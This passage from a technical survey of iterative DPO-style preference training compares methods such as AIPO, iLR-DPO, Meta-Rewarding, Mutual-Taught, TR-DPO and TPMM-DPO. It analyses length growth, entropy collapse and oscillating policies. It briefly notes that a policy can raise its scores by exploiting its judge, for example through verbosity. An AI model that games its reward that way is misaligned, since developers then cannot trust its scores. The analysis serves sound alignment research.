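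In iterative runs with the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo, the changed margin led to much shorter answers than other losses did, with competitive scores. Adding only the likelihood term to DPO made little difference, but adding it to the changed margin improved performance at a given length. The table compares AIPO with self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), another iterative method. Win rates are in per cent.

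| Model | Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length in characters | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SPPO | 28.5 | 31.0 | 2,163 | 21.8 |
| Mistral 7B | AIPO | 29.6 | 37.8 | 2,423 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPPO | 38.8 | 39.9 | 2,066 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | AIPO | 46.2 | 45.3 | 1,977 | 33.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SPPO | 53.3 | 47.7 | 1,803 | 51.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AIPO | 57.1 | 54.1 | 1,986 | 56.7 |

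AIPO had the higher length-controlled win rate each time, but its answers were shorter only with Llama 3. The researchers selected each AIPO model by its Arena-Hard score, so AIPO's scores in that column are somewhat inflated.

Shen and colleagues also found that, with the total number of pairs fixed, more rounds with fewer pairs each gave better and more stable results. Stronger base models generally had fewer problems with answer length, though the training data and method also mattered.

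### Penalising length directly

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, put the difference in length, measured in tokens, straight into the loss. Their method is called iLR-DPO:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha(|y^+|-|y^-|)\big)$$

They set α to 0.02. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the loss starts as though the policy already preferred it with 88 per cent probability, so the policy learns little from the pair. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the initial update is about seven times as strong.

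The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter OpenChat model for three rounds, using the 34-billion-parameter Starling reward model to score answers. The first round used existing answers and no length penalty. MT-Bench, shown in the table, tests multi-turn conversation on a ten-point scale.

| | Base model | One round of DPO | Iterative DPO, round 3 | iLR-DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 17.7% | 29.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
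| Raw win rate | 12.4% | 30.4% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| Average length in characters | 1,376 | – | about 5,600 | 2,045 |
| Arena-Hard | 13.0% | 22.1% | 18.1% | 20.7% |
| MT-Bench | 6.59 | 6.50 | 6.41 | 7.02 |

The paper's text gives the length-controlled win rate of iterative DPO as 12 per cent. This is probably a mistake, since 12 points is the gap between the two win rates in its results table.

Without the penalty, answers grew to about four times their original length and contained meaningless repetition. AlpacaEval scores still rose, even after adjustment for length, but the Arena-Hard score fell below its level after a single round. A developer who relied on AlpacaEval alone could have missed the decline.

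The penalty kept length almost constant after the first round but did not prevent other damage. GSM8K accuracy fell from 73.7 per cent after the first round to 65.8 per cent after the third. The Arena-Hard score also stayed slightly below its first-round level.

Length penalties sometimes have a smaller effect. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), iterative DPO produced answers averaging 1,709 in length. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward reduced this only to 1,689, and adding a penalty to the DPO loss reduced it to 1,613. Differences in the strength of the penalty and in how much growth it has to counteract probably explain much of the gap between these results and Liu and colleagues' result.

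### Training the judge alongside the policy

A length penalty corrects one known error. Updating the judge could in principle correct errors that nobody has identified, but fresh human labels are expensive. Two methods try to update the judge without them.

#### Meta-Rewarding

CREAM softens the labels of an unreliable self-judge, whereas *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to improve the self-judge. One model writes answers, judges them, and acts as a "meta-judge" that compares its own judgements. At the start of each round, the model writes seven answers per prompt and judges each one 11 times. The average scores determine which pairs of answers are used to train it to write answers.

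To train the model to judge, the method picks the answer whose 11 scores vary most. The meta-judge compares the judgements of this answer two at a time, in both orders because it tends to favour a particular position. The judgements it ranks highest and lowest form a second kind of preference pair, and DPO trains on both kinds together.

The researchers also control length when they select answers. They treat answers with scores near the top as equally good and use the shortest as the chosen answer. For the rejected answer, they use the longest of those with scores near the bottom. If scores range from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is 10 per cent, for example, every answer with a score of at least 4.8 is eligible to be chosen.

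The table compares length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for Meta-Rewarding and a self-rewarding loop that has the same kind of length control but does not train the judge. Both runs used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, which scored 22.9% before its initial fine-tuning on judging examples.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
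| Meta-Rewarding | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Average answer length stayed close to 2,000 characters in both runs. Turning off length control in only the fourth round of Meta-Rewarding raised the average from 2,003 to 2,212 characters. The final Arena-Hard scores were 29.1 and 27.3 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. After four rounds, it agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4 per cent of one set of answer pairs, compared with 53.0 per cent for the ordinary self-rewarding judge and 56.0 per cent for the original chat model. When each judge selected its own best and worst answers, the two trained judges agreed with GPT-4 equally often, about 64 per cent of the time.

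Adding another layer of self-judgement created a new reward error, because the meta-judge became badly biased towards higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge from the first round preferred the one with the higher score 63 per cent of the time, and the meta-judge from the second round did so 98 per cent of the time. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers apart. The first two rounds trained both the judge and the policy, but the last two trained only the policy.

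When the researchers used Starling, an external judge, to choose the answers in the first round, the length-controlled win rate was lower than with the self-judge (24.6 per cent compared with 27.9 per cent). They suspect length bias was the reason. Liu and colleagues' answers also grew to 5,600 characters with Starling as the judge, which supports the view that the judge contributes to length growth.

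#### Mutual-Taught

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, keep the judge separate and use the policy's progress to train it:

1. The policy writes five answers per prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO updates the policy.
2. The reward model compares saved checkpoints with the previous policy on 2,000 prompts, and the checkpoint with the highest win rate goes forward.
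3. The old and new policies both answer another set of prompts, and each new answer counts as better than the old one.
4. The researchers discard a pair if the reward model scores the new answer far below the old one.
5. The original reward model trains on the remaining pairs, together with some of the pairs used to train the policy.

Like Temporal Self-Rewarding, the method assumes that later answers are better than earlier ones. This is risky if the policy has raised its scores only by exploiting the judge. The filter would keep the later answers because they score highly, and the reward model would learn to prefer them even more.

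Two policy rounds nevertheless brought the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model to a length-controlled win rate of 54.1 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for three rounds of iterative DPO with a fixed judge. The corresponding Arena-Hard scores were 38.4 and 34.7 per cent. The fixed-judge run trained its policy on more prompts, so extra policy data does not explain the difference.

The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how well judges rank answers, rose from 84.7 to 87.0 per cent. Almost all of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4 to 95.7 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly.

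The judge is better tested by using it to train a policy that played no part in its own training. Shi and colleagues ran one round of DPO on a Mistral 7B model with each version of the reward model. The length-controlled win rate rose from 42.0 per cent with the original judge to 46.8 per cent with the final one. The raw win rate rose more, from 42.8 to 51.0 per cent, so the final judge may also have favoured longer answers. The main Llama policy's answers grew from 1,943 to 2,177 characters between its two rounds, even though the researchers chose short answers among those with above-average scores.

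A familiar problem appeared when the researchers split the 40,000 prompts from the two policy rounds into four smaller sets and trained for four rounds.

| Round | Wins over the previous policy, according to the reward model | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

The reward model still ranked the fourth policy above the third, although the fourth policy's win rate on AlpacaEval was 4.6 points lower. Shi and colleagues stop training if the best checkpoint wins less than 60 per cent of comparisons with the previous policy, a rule that would have kept the third policy. A 50 per cent threshold would have stopped training too late. Their threshold suits this run, but the right value probably depends on the judge and the amount of training in each round.

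## How repeated updates concentrate the policy or make it oscillate

Even if every label matched people's preferences exactly, repeated updates could still push nearly all the probability onto one answer or make the policy oscillate. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* shows this in a mathematical model of the training loop. The model includes only the preferences, the sampling, the reference model and the size of each update, without a neural network.

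### A model of the loop

The model covers one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. A preference matrix P holds the judge's preferences, where P_ij is the probability that answer i beats answer j. The Bradley-Terry model would derive these probabilities from hidden scores, but P can hold any probabilities, including inconsistent ones. The developer controls three settings:

- λ is the share of compared answers that the current policy writes. The rest come from a fixed source π₀, such as an earlier model.
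- α is the weight of the current policy in the reference model. The remaining weight goes to a fixed base model, π_ref.
- η is the update strength. It equals 1/β in the usual notation for DPO and IPO, so β = 0.1 corresponds to η = 10.

Pang and colleagues' loop has λ = 1 and α = 1, while Kakao's fixed reference for Kanana corresponds to α = 0.

In each round, an answer's score is its average win rate against the sampled answers. The update multiplies the answer's reference probability by a factor that is exponential in this score, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

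$$\pi_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;\pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\Big(\eta\sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_t(j)\Big),\qquad \mu_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

This is the exact minimum of the IPO loss when comparisons are unlimited. The researchers call the process MRS-IPO (mixed reference and sampling) and also analyse a version with the DPO loss.

### Two answers and a correct judge

Suppose that answer A beats answer B 60 per cent of the time, η is 5, and the policy and base model both start at 50 per cent for each answer. Against a sample of A, answer A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.4. Against a sample of B, they score 0.6 and 0.5. A therefore leads by 0.1 whatever the mixture of samples, and each round adds 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to its log-odds. If g is the current log-odds of A over B and g₀ is the base model's, the next value is:

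$$g' = \alpha g + (1-\alpha)\,g_0 + 0.5$$

The table shows the probability of A in per cent.

| Weight α | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| 0.5 | 62.2 | 70.6 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| 0.9 | 62.2 | 79.5 | 96.3 | 99.3 |
| 1 | 62.2 | 81.8 | 99.3 | 100 |

With α = 1, each round starts from the previous round's result and adds the same preference again. The judge is correct throughout, so entropy collapse can occur without labelling errors.

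Whether this is degeneration depends on why 60 per cent of comparisons favour A. If A is the right answer to a factual question and the comparisons are noisy, the policy should concentrate on A. If four in ten users prefer B, the policy gives almost none of those users the answer they want.

Soft labels do not prevent the collapse, because they limit only how far the policy moves from its reference model in one round. At the same η, DPO with the correct label of 0.6 also moves the policy further than IPO does, adding 5 × logit(0.6), or about 2 nats, per round, compared with 0.5 for IPO. With DPO, the probability of A settles at 88 per cent for α = 0 and 98 per cent for α = 0.5.

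A developer who runs two or three rounds would hardly notice the effect of a weak anchor to the base model. After three rounds, the policy with α = 0.9 is only about two points behind the one with α = 1, although the two behave in qualitatively different ways in the long run.

The paper proves a more general result for strongly transitive preferences. These have a consistent ranking in which the preference between two answers is at least as strong as the preference between either of them and any answer ranked in between. If the ranking has no complete ties and α = 1, entropy falls in every round after some point, and the policy converges to the top answer alone. With α below 1, every answer keeps some probability, though it may be very small.

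### Whether a diverse reference model helps

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* argues that a more diverse reference model cannot fundamentally prevent concentration, because repeated rounds geometrically dilute the influence of anything fixed. The two-answer example contradicts the explanation. For any α below 1, the log-odds settle at:

$$g^* = g_0 + \frac{0.5}{1-\alpha}$$

The base model's log-odds g₀ keep their full effect on the policy, however many rounds follow. If the policy starts from a different model, the influence of that starting point fades over the rounds. The table shows the final probability of A for three base models.

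| Weight α | Base model gives A 12% | Base model gives A 50% | Base model gives A 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% | 62.2% | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| 0.9 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

At α = 0.5, B ends up with a probability of 27 per cent if the base model gives A and B equal probability, but only 5 per cent if the base model already favours A. A diverse reference therefore helps when α is small or moderate. At α = 0.9, the accumulated push of 5 nats is much larger than ordinary differences between base models, so the paper's practical warning holds.

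The same reasoning applies to any number of answers. If w_i is an answer's average win rate against the final mixture of samples, every resting point with α below 1 satisfies:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(i)}{\pi^*(j)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)}+\frac{\eta}{1-\alpha}\,(w_i-w_j)$$

A partly moving reference thus has the same long-run effect as a fixed reference with a stronger update. With α = 0.9, the effective strength is ten times η, which is equivalent to cutting β from 0.2 to 0.02.

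The error seems to come from the last step of the collapse theorem, where the final bound omits the base model's log-odds that appear in the detailed proof. With η = 5, α = 0.99, λ = 0.5 and an even, fixed source of samples, the printed bound puts the final probability of A at 99.8 per cent or more. But if the base model favours B by 60 nats, that probability is actually below 0.01 per cent. Long answers can easily differ by tens of nats in log-probability, although a 60-nat gap would be absurd for one-word answers. The reference model may therefore matter more in a real language model than the small examples suggest.

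The paper also suggests that mixing in samples from a diverse fixed source is unlikely to help. This does hold in the two-answer example, where A leads by 0.1 against any mixture, so the source of the samples makes no difference.

### When the source of the samples matters

With more than two answers, sampling can change how fast the policy concentrates. Suppose A beats B 73 per cent of the time and both nearly always beat a large group of poor answers. If 90 per cent of samples are poor, comparisons rarely distinguish A from B, and their average win rates differ by only 0.03. Once the policy has improved and only 10 per cent of samples are poor, the difference is 0.21. With the same judge and η, the update then separates A from B about six times as strongly. The paper proves a general version of this effect for one round of IPO, provided that the better answer's advantage is concentrated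 in comparisons with strong opponents.

On-policy sampling can also correct a mistake. Suppose that A beats both B and C 55 per cent of the time, while B beats C 95 per cent of the time. A is the only answer that beats both of the others, but B has the higher average win rate against an even mixture of all three (63 per cent compared with 53 per cent) because it beats C so often. If the samples always come from this even mixture, IPO keeps favouring B. If they come from the current policy instead, with η = 5 and α = 1, C soon becomes rare and A overtakes B in the fifth round. The paper proves that no fixed sampling distribution puts the best answer first for every preference matrix, but that a distribution suited to the particular preferences can.

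### Preferences that go in a circle

A policy cannot settle on a best answer if every answer loses to another. Three users can produce such preferences even if each is consistent. Suppose one ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Then two users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can represent this cycle.

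When the policy leans towards A, more of the compared answers are A, so C wins more often because it beats A. The next policies lean towards C, which helps B, and later ones lean towards B, which helps A. The table shows this example for IPO with λ = 1, α = 0.9, η = 10 and an even base model.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| 4 | 17% | 44% | 39% |
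| 6 | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| 8 | 75% | 12% | 13% |
| 10 | 27% | 3% | 71% |
| 12 | 2% | 25% | 73% |

In all 12 rounds, the new policy beats its predecessor, winning between 50 and 55 per cent of comparisons. Yet every policy in the table wins exactly half its comparisons with an even mixture of the three answers, so the run makes no overall progress. A developer who compared each policy only with the previous one could mistake the cycle for slow improvement. Shi and colleagues' rule of stopping when the win rate is below 60 per cent would end this run at once, but a 50 per cent threshold would let it continue.

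The condition for oscillation follows from a small departure from the even split. One round keeps a fraction α of the departure and adds a push at right angles to it, ηλa/√3 times as large, where a is the margin of each preference over one half. By Pythagoras's theorem, the departure grows if:

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\eta^2\lambda^2}{3}>1$$

The policy then spirals away from the even split. When α is below 1, it cannot settle elsewhere, because the even split is the only fixed point in this example. The second term is 16 times as large for DPO, because DPO responds about four times as strongly to a preference near one half.

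A separate theorem guarantees that IPO settles, whatever the preferences, if:

$$\alpha+\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\,\lVert P-\tfrac12\rVert<1$$

P − ½ is the matrix P with 0.5 subtracted from every entry, and its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The next table gives the resulting limits on η for the three-user example (a = 1/6) with λ = 1.

| Weight α | IPO certain to settle | IPO oscillates | DPO oscillates |
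|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | η below 6.9 | η above 10.4 | η above 2.6 |
| 0.5 | η below 3.5 | η above 9.0 | η above 2.3 |
| 0.9 | η below 0.7 | η above 4.5 | η above 1.1 |
| 1 | no guarantee | any η | any η |

At the common setting of β = 0.1 (η = 10), DPO would oscillate in this example even with a fixed reference model. To stop the oscillation, the developer would have to take about three quarters of the samples from the fixed source. These figures assume that every round trains to the exact optimum, which real runs don't do.

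The guarantee is only that the policy will settle, possibly on almost a single answer. Its condition is also very strict when there are many possible answers. Using the paper's worst-case value for the norm, a prompt with 1,000 possible answers and fully on-policy sampling would need η below 0.004, or β above 250, even with a fixed reference. Larger updates may also be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, the condition is little help in choosing β for a language model.

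Another way to deal with cycles is to average over the rounds. The Nash algorithm in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) does this by returning an equal mixture of the policies from every round instead of the last policy.

### Simulations with HelpSteer scores

The researchers tested their theory on preferences derived from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of 35,331 answers. People had scored each answer on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers built each case as follows:

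1. Take a prompt with at least four answers and pick four of them at random.
2. For each of the six pairs, pick one attribute at random.
3. Apply the sigmoid to the difference between the two scores on that attribute. The result is the probability that one answer beats the other.

This produced 7,497 cases, of which 4,924 were strongly transitive and 118 contained a cycle. The researchers dropped the other 2,455. They ran each remaining case under various settings for 3,000 rounds from an even start.

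The results broadly matched the theory. In the transitive cases, a larger α or η lowered the final entropy, eventually almost to zero. In the cyclic cases, increasing either one made the probabilities swing more widely on average, although the cases differed a lot. The same patterns appeared in two example cases when the researchers estimated each preference from only five simulated comparisons. With DPO, α had little effect on the strength of the cycles, which depended mainly on η and λ.

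The cyclic cases are weak evidence about people's preferences. Ranking answers by their scores on one attribute, or by any fixed weighted average of the five, never produces a cycle. The cycles arise because the procedure might use a different attribute for each pair, comparing A with B on correctness, B with C on verbosity and C with A on coherence. It also treats the more verbose answer as better whenever it compares answers on verbosity. Even so, only 1.6 per cent of the cases contained a cycle. The simulations show what happens if preferences are cyclic, but not how often they are.

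The paper's summary also oversimplifies the effect of sampling. More on-policy sampling strengthened the cycles, but in the transitive cases it slightly raised the final entropy with both IPO and DPO. The IPO collapse theorem suggests the opposite effect on entropy because its bound contains an extra factor of λ, which appears to be a mistake because the sampled mixture already accounts for λ. With the extra factor, the formula would leave the policy at the base model when λ = 0, but in the two-answer example the policy moves to 62 per cent.

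Ties could explain the higher entropy. Suppose that answers A and B tie with each other, but A does better against C. If answers are sampled evenly from a fixed source, C keeps appearing and the policy learns to favour A. On-policy sampling makes C rare, so the comparisons no longer distinguish A from B. In one such case with four answers, η = 5 and α = 0.95, A ends with 99.7 per cent of the probability under even sampling, while A and B end with about half each under fully on-policy sampling.

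The simulations adjust the probability of each of the four answers separately instead of training a language model, so raising one probability changes the others only through rescaling. In a real network, answers share parameters, which is how likelihood displacement can move probability to answers that nobody rated. Each simulated update also reaches the optimum for known preferences in one step. Real training uses a limited number of pairs and usually stops before the optimum, which would slow concentration, although hard labels on pairs seen only once could speed it up.

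The policy's starting weights have no separate role in the model, because only the reference and the samples affect each update. But in experiments by Wolf and colleagues and by Roe and colleagues, continuing from the latest weights did more harm than restarting. The model's 3,000 rounds are also far more than the two to five in most language-model experiments, so its final entropies describe a limit that few real runs would reach.

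### A guarantee for self-rewarding

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves a guarantee for a loop that uses log-probabilities as rewards and has no outside judge, and presents the result as an explanation of why such loops improve instead of collapsing.

The analysis depends on the policy condition number κ, which is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that probability is always 1 per cent, κ is 100. The paper proves that when the initial value κ₀ is large compared with the number of training pairs, a single round can fail, meaning that the new model gives its own most likely answer a probability of at most one half.

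The threshold of one half matters because models often use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next token at every step. If an answer's probability exceeds one half, greedy decoding always finds it, but below that it can miss even the most likely answer. Suppose that one complete answer has a probability of 40 per cent, while two others share a different first token and have 30 per cent each. Greedy decoding picks the shared first token, which has a total probability of 60 per cent, and so misses the most likely answer.

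After T rounds with n pairs each, the guarantee bounds the share of prompts on which the model gives its top answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. With constants and logarithmic factors left out, the bound is:

$$\frac{S+R_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}},\qquad S=c^{-1/2},\qquad R_T=\sqrt{\kappa_0\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{1-T}}$$

Here c is the lowest probability of the top answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the second most likely answer. With enough data, the bound becomes small, so the model puts nearly all its probability on the top answer for most prompts.

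If δ is 0.01, success means that one answer has more than 99 per cent of the probability. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* would call such a policy collapsed. The condition number also reaches its best possible value, 1, when the policy always gives a single answer.

The bound does not depend on whether that answer is right. The ideal update raises every probability to the same power and rescales, so the most likely answer at the start remains the most likely. If that answer is correct on 70 per cent of prompts but random samples are correct only half the time, the loop can raise the accuracy of samples to 70 per cent. Greedy decoding may improve too. On the other 30 per cent of prompts, however, the model becomes nearly certain of a wrong answer, and drawing more samples no longer helps.

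The theorem requires β to be at most of order 1/√n, which makes this concentration very fast. If the constant is 1 and n is 10,000, β is 0.01 and the ideal update raises the odds to the power of 101. With only two possible answers, one that starts with a 51 per cent chance would reach 98 per cent in one round.

The definition of c undermines the paper's conclusion that iteration overcomes a poor initial model. The paper emphasises that the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially, but c covers every round, including the start, so κ₀ can never exceed 1/c. The shrinking term is therefore never larger than the constant term beside it, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. A very uncertain initial model makes c small, which weakens the guarantee however many rounds follow.

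This matters most for long answers. If every token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 90 per cent, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. With γ and δ both 0.1, the bound would be uninformative until each round had more than ten trillion pairs. The bound is more plausible for multiple-choice questions or short final answers, where c can be large.

The guarantee also assumes that the model can represent the ideal update exactly. The proofs cover finite sets of models and linear softmax models, and the paper describes extending them to Transformers as an open problem. The theorem does not cover loops in which the model scores answers by following a written grading prompt, as Yuan and colleagues' model did.

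Both papers' mathematical results predict that the policy concentrates when its latest version serves as the reference, but they differ in what determines which response it concentrates on. Suppose the external judge prefers A to B 60 per cent of the time, but the initial policy gives A a probability of only 40 per cent. The table shows A's probability with the external judge (IPO, η = 5, α = 1) and with self-rewarding (β = 1).

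| Round | External judge | Self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 83.1% | 0.2% |

The external judge adds the same amount to A's log-odds each round and so reverses the initial ranking. Self-rewarding doubles the existing lead, so it concentrates the policy faster and preserves the initial ranking.

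## Tying the policy to earlier models and data

Developers can slow the concentration of probability by tying the policy to earlier models or data, but every such constraint also limits some useful changes.

| Anchor | What it holds fixed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| First model as permanent reference | The price of moving away from the first model | Limits total improvement and preserves the first model's faults |
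| Periodically refreshed reference | The price of moving away since the last refresh | Sets no limit on total drift |
| Blend of past models | Some pull towards each earlier stage | Needs stored checkpoints and a choice of weights |
| Replay of old answers or pairs | Part of the training data | Old answers may be worse than the policy's current ones |

### How small steps add up

For any answer, the total change in log-probability is the sum of the changes in each round:

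$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

If the reference is always the latest policy, the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. Suppose that answer lengths follow a bell curve with an average of 400 words and a standard deviation of 100, and that the judge's score rises steadily with length. Each round then moves the average a fixed distance from the reference model's average, say 50 words. The table shows how many words are added to the average length with different references. A blended reference averages the models' log-probabilities.

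| Reference model | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 6 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal blend of first and latest | 50 | 88 | 98 | 100 |
| Equal blend of all models so far | 50 | 92 | 123 | 180 |
| Latest model | 50 | 150 | 300 | 1,000 |

The KL divergence between a bell curve and a shifted copy of it is half the square of the shift in standard deviations. If each round shifts the policy by half a standard deviation in the same direction, with the latest model as reference, the divergence between successive policies is 0.125 nats in every round, but the divergence from the first model reaches 4.5 nats by the sixth. A developer who tracked only the divergence from the current reference would miss this increase.

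Drift from earlier policies is useful if the reward is accurate. He et al. speed it up with accelerated preference optimisation, which pushes each new policy further in the direction of its last update before using it as the next reference. After three rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the length-controlled win rate was 31.7 per cent, 1.8 percentage points above ordinary iterative DPO. Their theory shows that the acceleration brings the policy closer to the optimum but also magnifies errors from having too few comparisons.

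### Refreshing the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, moved the reference model during a single pass over a fixed set of pairs. Their method, Trust-Region DPO (TR-DPO), has two versions. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference model at regular intervals. A soft update blends the two sets of weights after every training update:

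$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow w\,\theta + (1-w)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* cites TR-DPO as an example of the partly moving reference in its theory, but TR-DPO has no permanent anchor. The theory gives the first model the same weight in every round, while each soft update in TR-DPO dilutes the old reference. With w = 0.6, the first model's share is 40 per cent after one update and 0.01 per cent after ten.

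As the margin grows, the gradient and curvature of the DPO loss both shrink, and refreshing the reference restores them. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this shrinkage can trap a policy that has started to make chosen answers less likely. They tested the idea on a tiny network that could produce nine sequences, using one preference pair. Under DPO, probability moved to sequences outside the pair, while both kinds of refresh reduced this shift and made the chosen sequence more likely. The explanation is incomplete, because a refresh strengthens the update for a pair without changing its direction.

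The larger experiments used 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and the UltraFeedback preference data. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

| Starting model | Loss | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model after SFT | DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Base model after SFT | IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Chat model | DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
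| Chat model | IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards refreshing the reference. The fixed-reference scores come from another team's paper with the same set-up, and the refresh settings for the base model were the best of several on this same benchmark. Refreshing also did not improve every skill. DPO from the base model scored 78.0 per cent on GSM8K with a fixed reference, 74.2 with soft updates and 72.0 with hard updates.

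The best interval between refreshes varied widely. For the Llama base model it was 32 updates, or about 14 refreshes over the run. On dialogue, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model won 30 per cent of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 51 per cent when the interval was 64 updates, but won 42 per cent and lost 34 per cent when it was 512. In the Llama experiments, intervals below 16 made training and generation unstable. One Pythia run with soft updates and a very small β produced repeated words.

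Two details make the cause of the gains less certain. With w = 0.6, a soft update after every step would keep the reference less than one update behind the policy on average. That should resemble a hard refresh at almost every step, yet the soft version beat DPO. The experiments may have used soft updates less often than the paper describes. On Reddit summaries, the listed data and batch sizes imply only about 573 updates, so a 512-update interval allows one refresh near the end, when the learning rate had fallen to about 13 per cent of its peak. A refresh that late is unlikely to explain a large improvement.

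Refreshing the reference model also weakens the anchor, so lowering β might work just as well. To check this, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia models with several values of β and compared GPT-4's ratings of their answers at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. The methods scored similarly at low divergence, but ordinary DPO's ratings fell earlier as divergence increased. This is the best evidence that refreshing has benefits beyond those of lowering β, although the ratings cover only 150 prompts.

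The gains are compatible with the theory of collapse, which describes the result of many rounds, each trained to its optimum. These runs made between one and about 14 refreshes and stopped after one pass. The pairs were also fixed, so a damaged policy's outputs could not become its next training data. The theory also predicts collapse towards the answer that the judge ranks highest, which should raise win rates at first. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured variety using the overlap between a model's outputs. Lowering β reduced variety under every method, but at equal variety the refreshed models received better ratings.

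### Blending past policies

*TPMM-DPO* takes its reference from the whole history of a run. After each round, it averages the weights of all the policies so far:

$$\theta^* = \sum_t a_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad a_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t a_t = 1$$

Training keeps the old policies frozen and learns only the shares a_t. The objective rewards shares that make the merged model give chosen answers a higher probability than rejected ones, with a bonus for spreading the shares evenly. The merged model is then the reference for the next DPO round.

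The experiment ran three rounds with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, starting from 12,000 pairs of helpful dialogue. After each round, a 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled new answers, and the researchers reversed 10 per cent of the labels at random. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, in per cent, with GPT-4.1-nano as judge. All three methods had the same win rate in round 1, 56.8.

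| Reference for the next round | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 61.5 | 59.7 | 51.1 |
| Equal average of past policies | 62.4 | 63.7 | 57.2 |
| Learned average of past policies | 62.9 | 68.4 | 58.7 |

Equal averaging alone prevented the decline, and learned shares added most of the further gain. Without the bonus for even shares, nearly all the weight went to one checkpoint and the final win rate was 63.0 per cent. Robust DPO reached 65.9 per cent without merging, so merging was not necessary for much of the benefit. sDPO, which splits the preference data into parts and updates the reference model between them, reached 61.8 per cent.

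With clean labels, ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round and ended at 63.9 per cent, so the decline in this experiment depended on label noise. TPMM-DPO still led by 6.9 points with clean labels, and by 8.7 points with 10 per cent of labels reversed, 5.7 with 30 per cent and 1.1 with 50 per cent, where labels carry no information. With 70 per cent reversed, it scored 46.4 against 42.8 for iterative DPO, but this may only mean that its policy learned less from mostly wrong labels.

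The main comparison lacks a run that keeps the SFT model as its reference throughout. A merged reference lies closer to the first model than the latest policy does, so some of the gain may come simply from keeping the policy closer to that model. The experiment also covers only three rounds with one small model, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would last.

### Using several reference models

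The references can also be entirely different models. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, combine them into one virtual reference for the DPO loss:

$$\tilde\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)=\left(\sum_k \frac{a_k}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}\right)^{-1}$$

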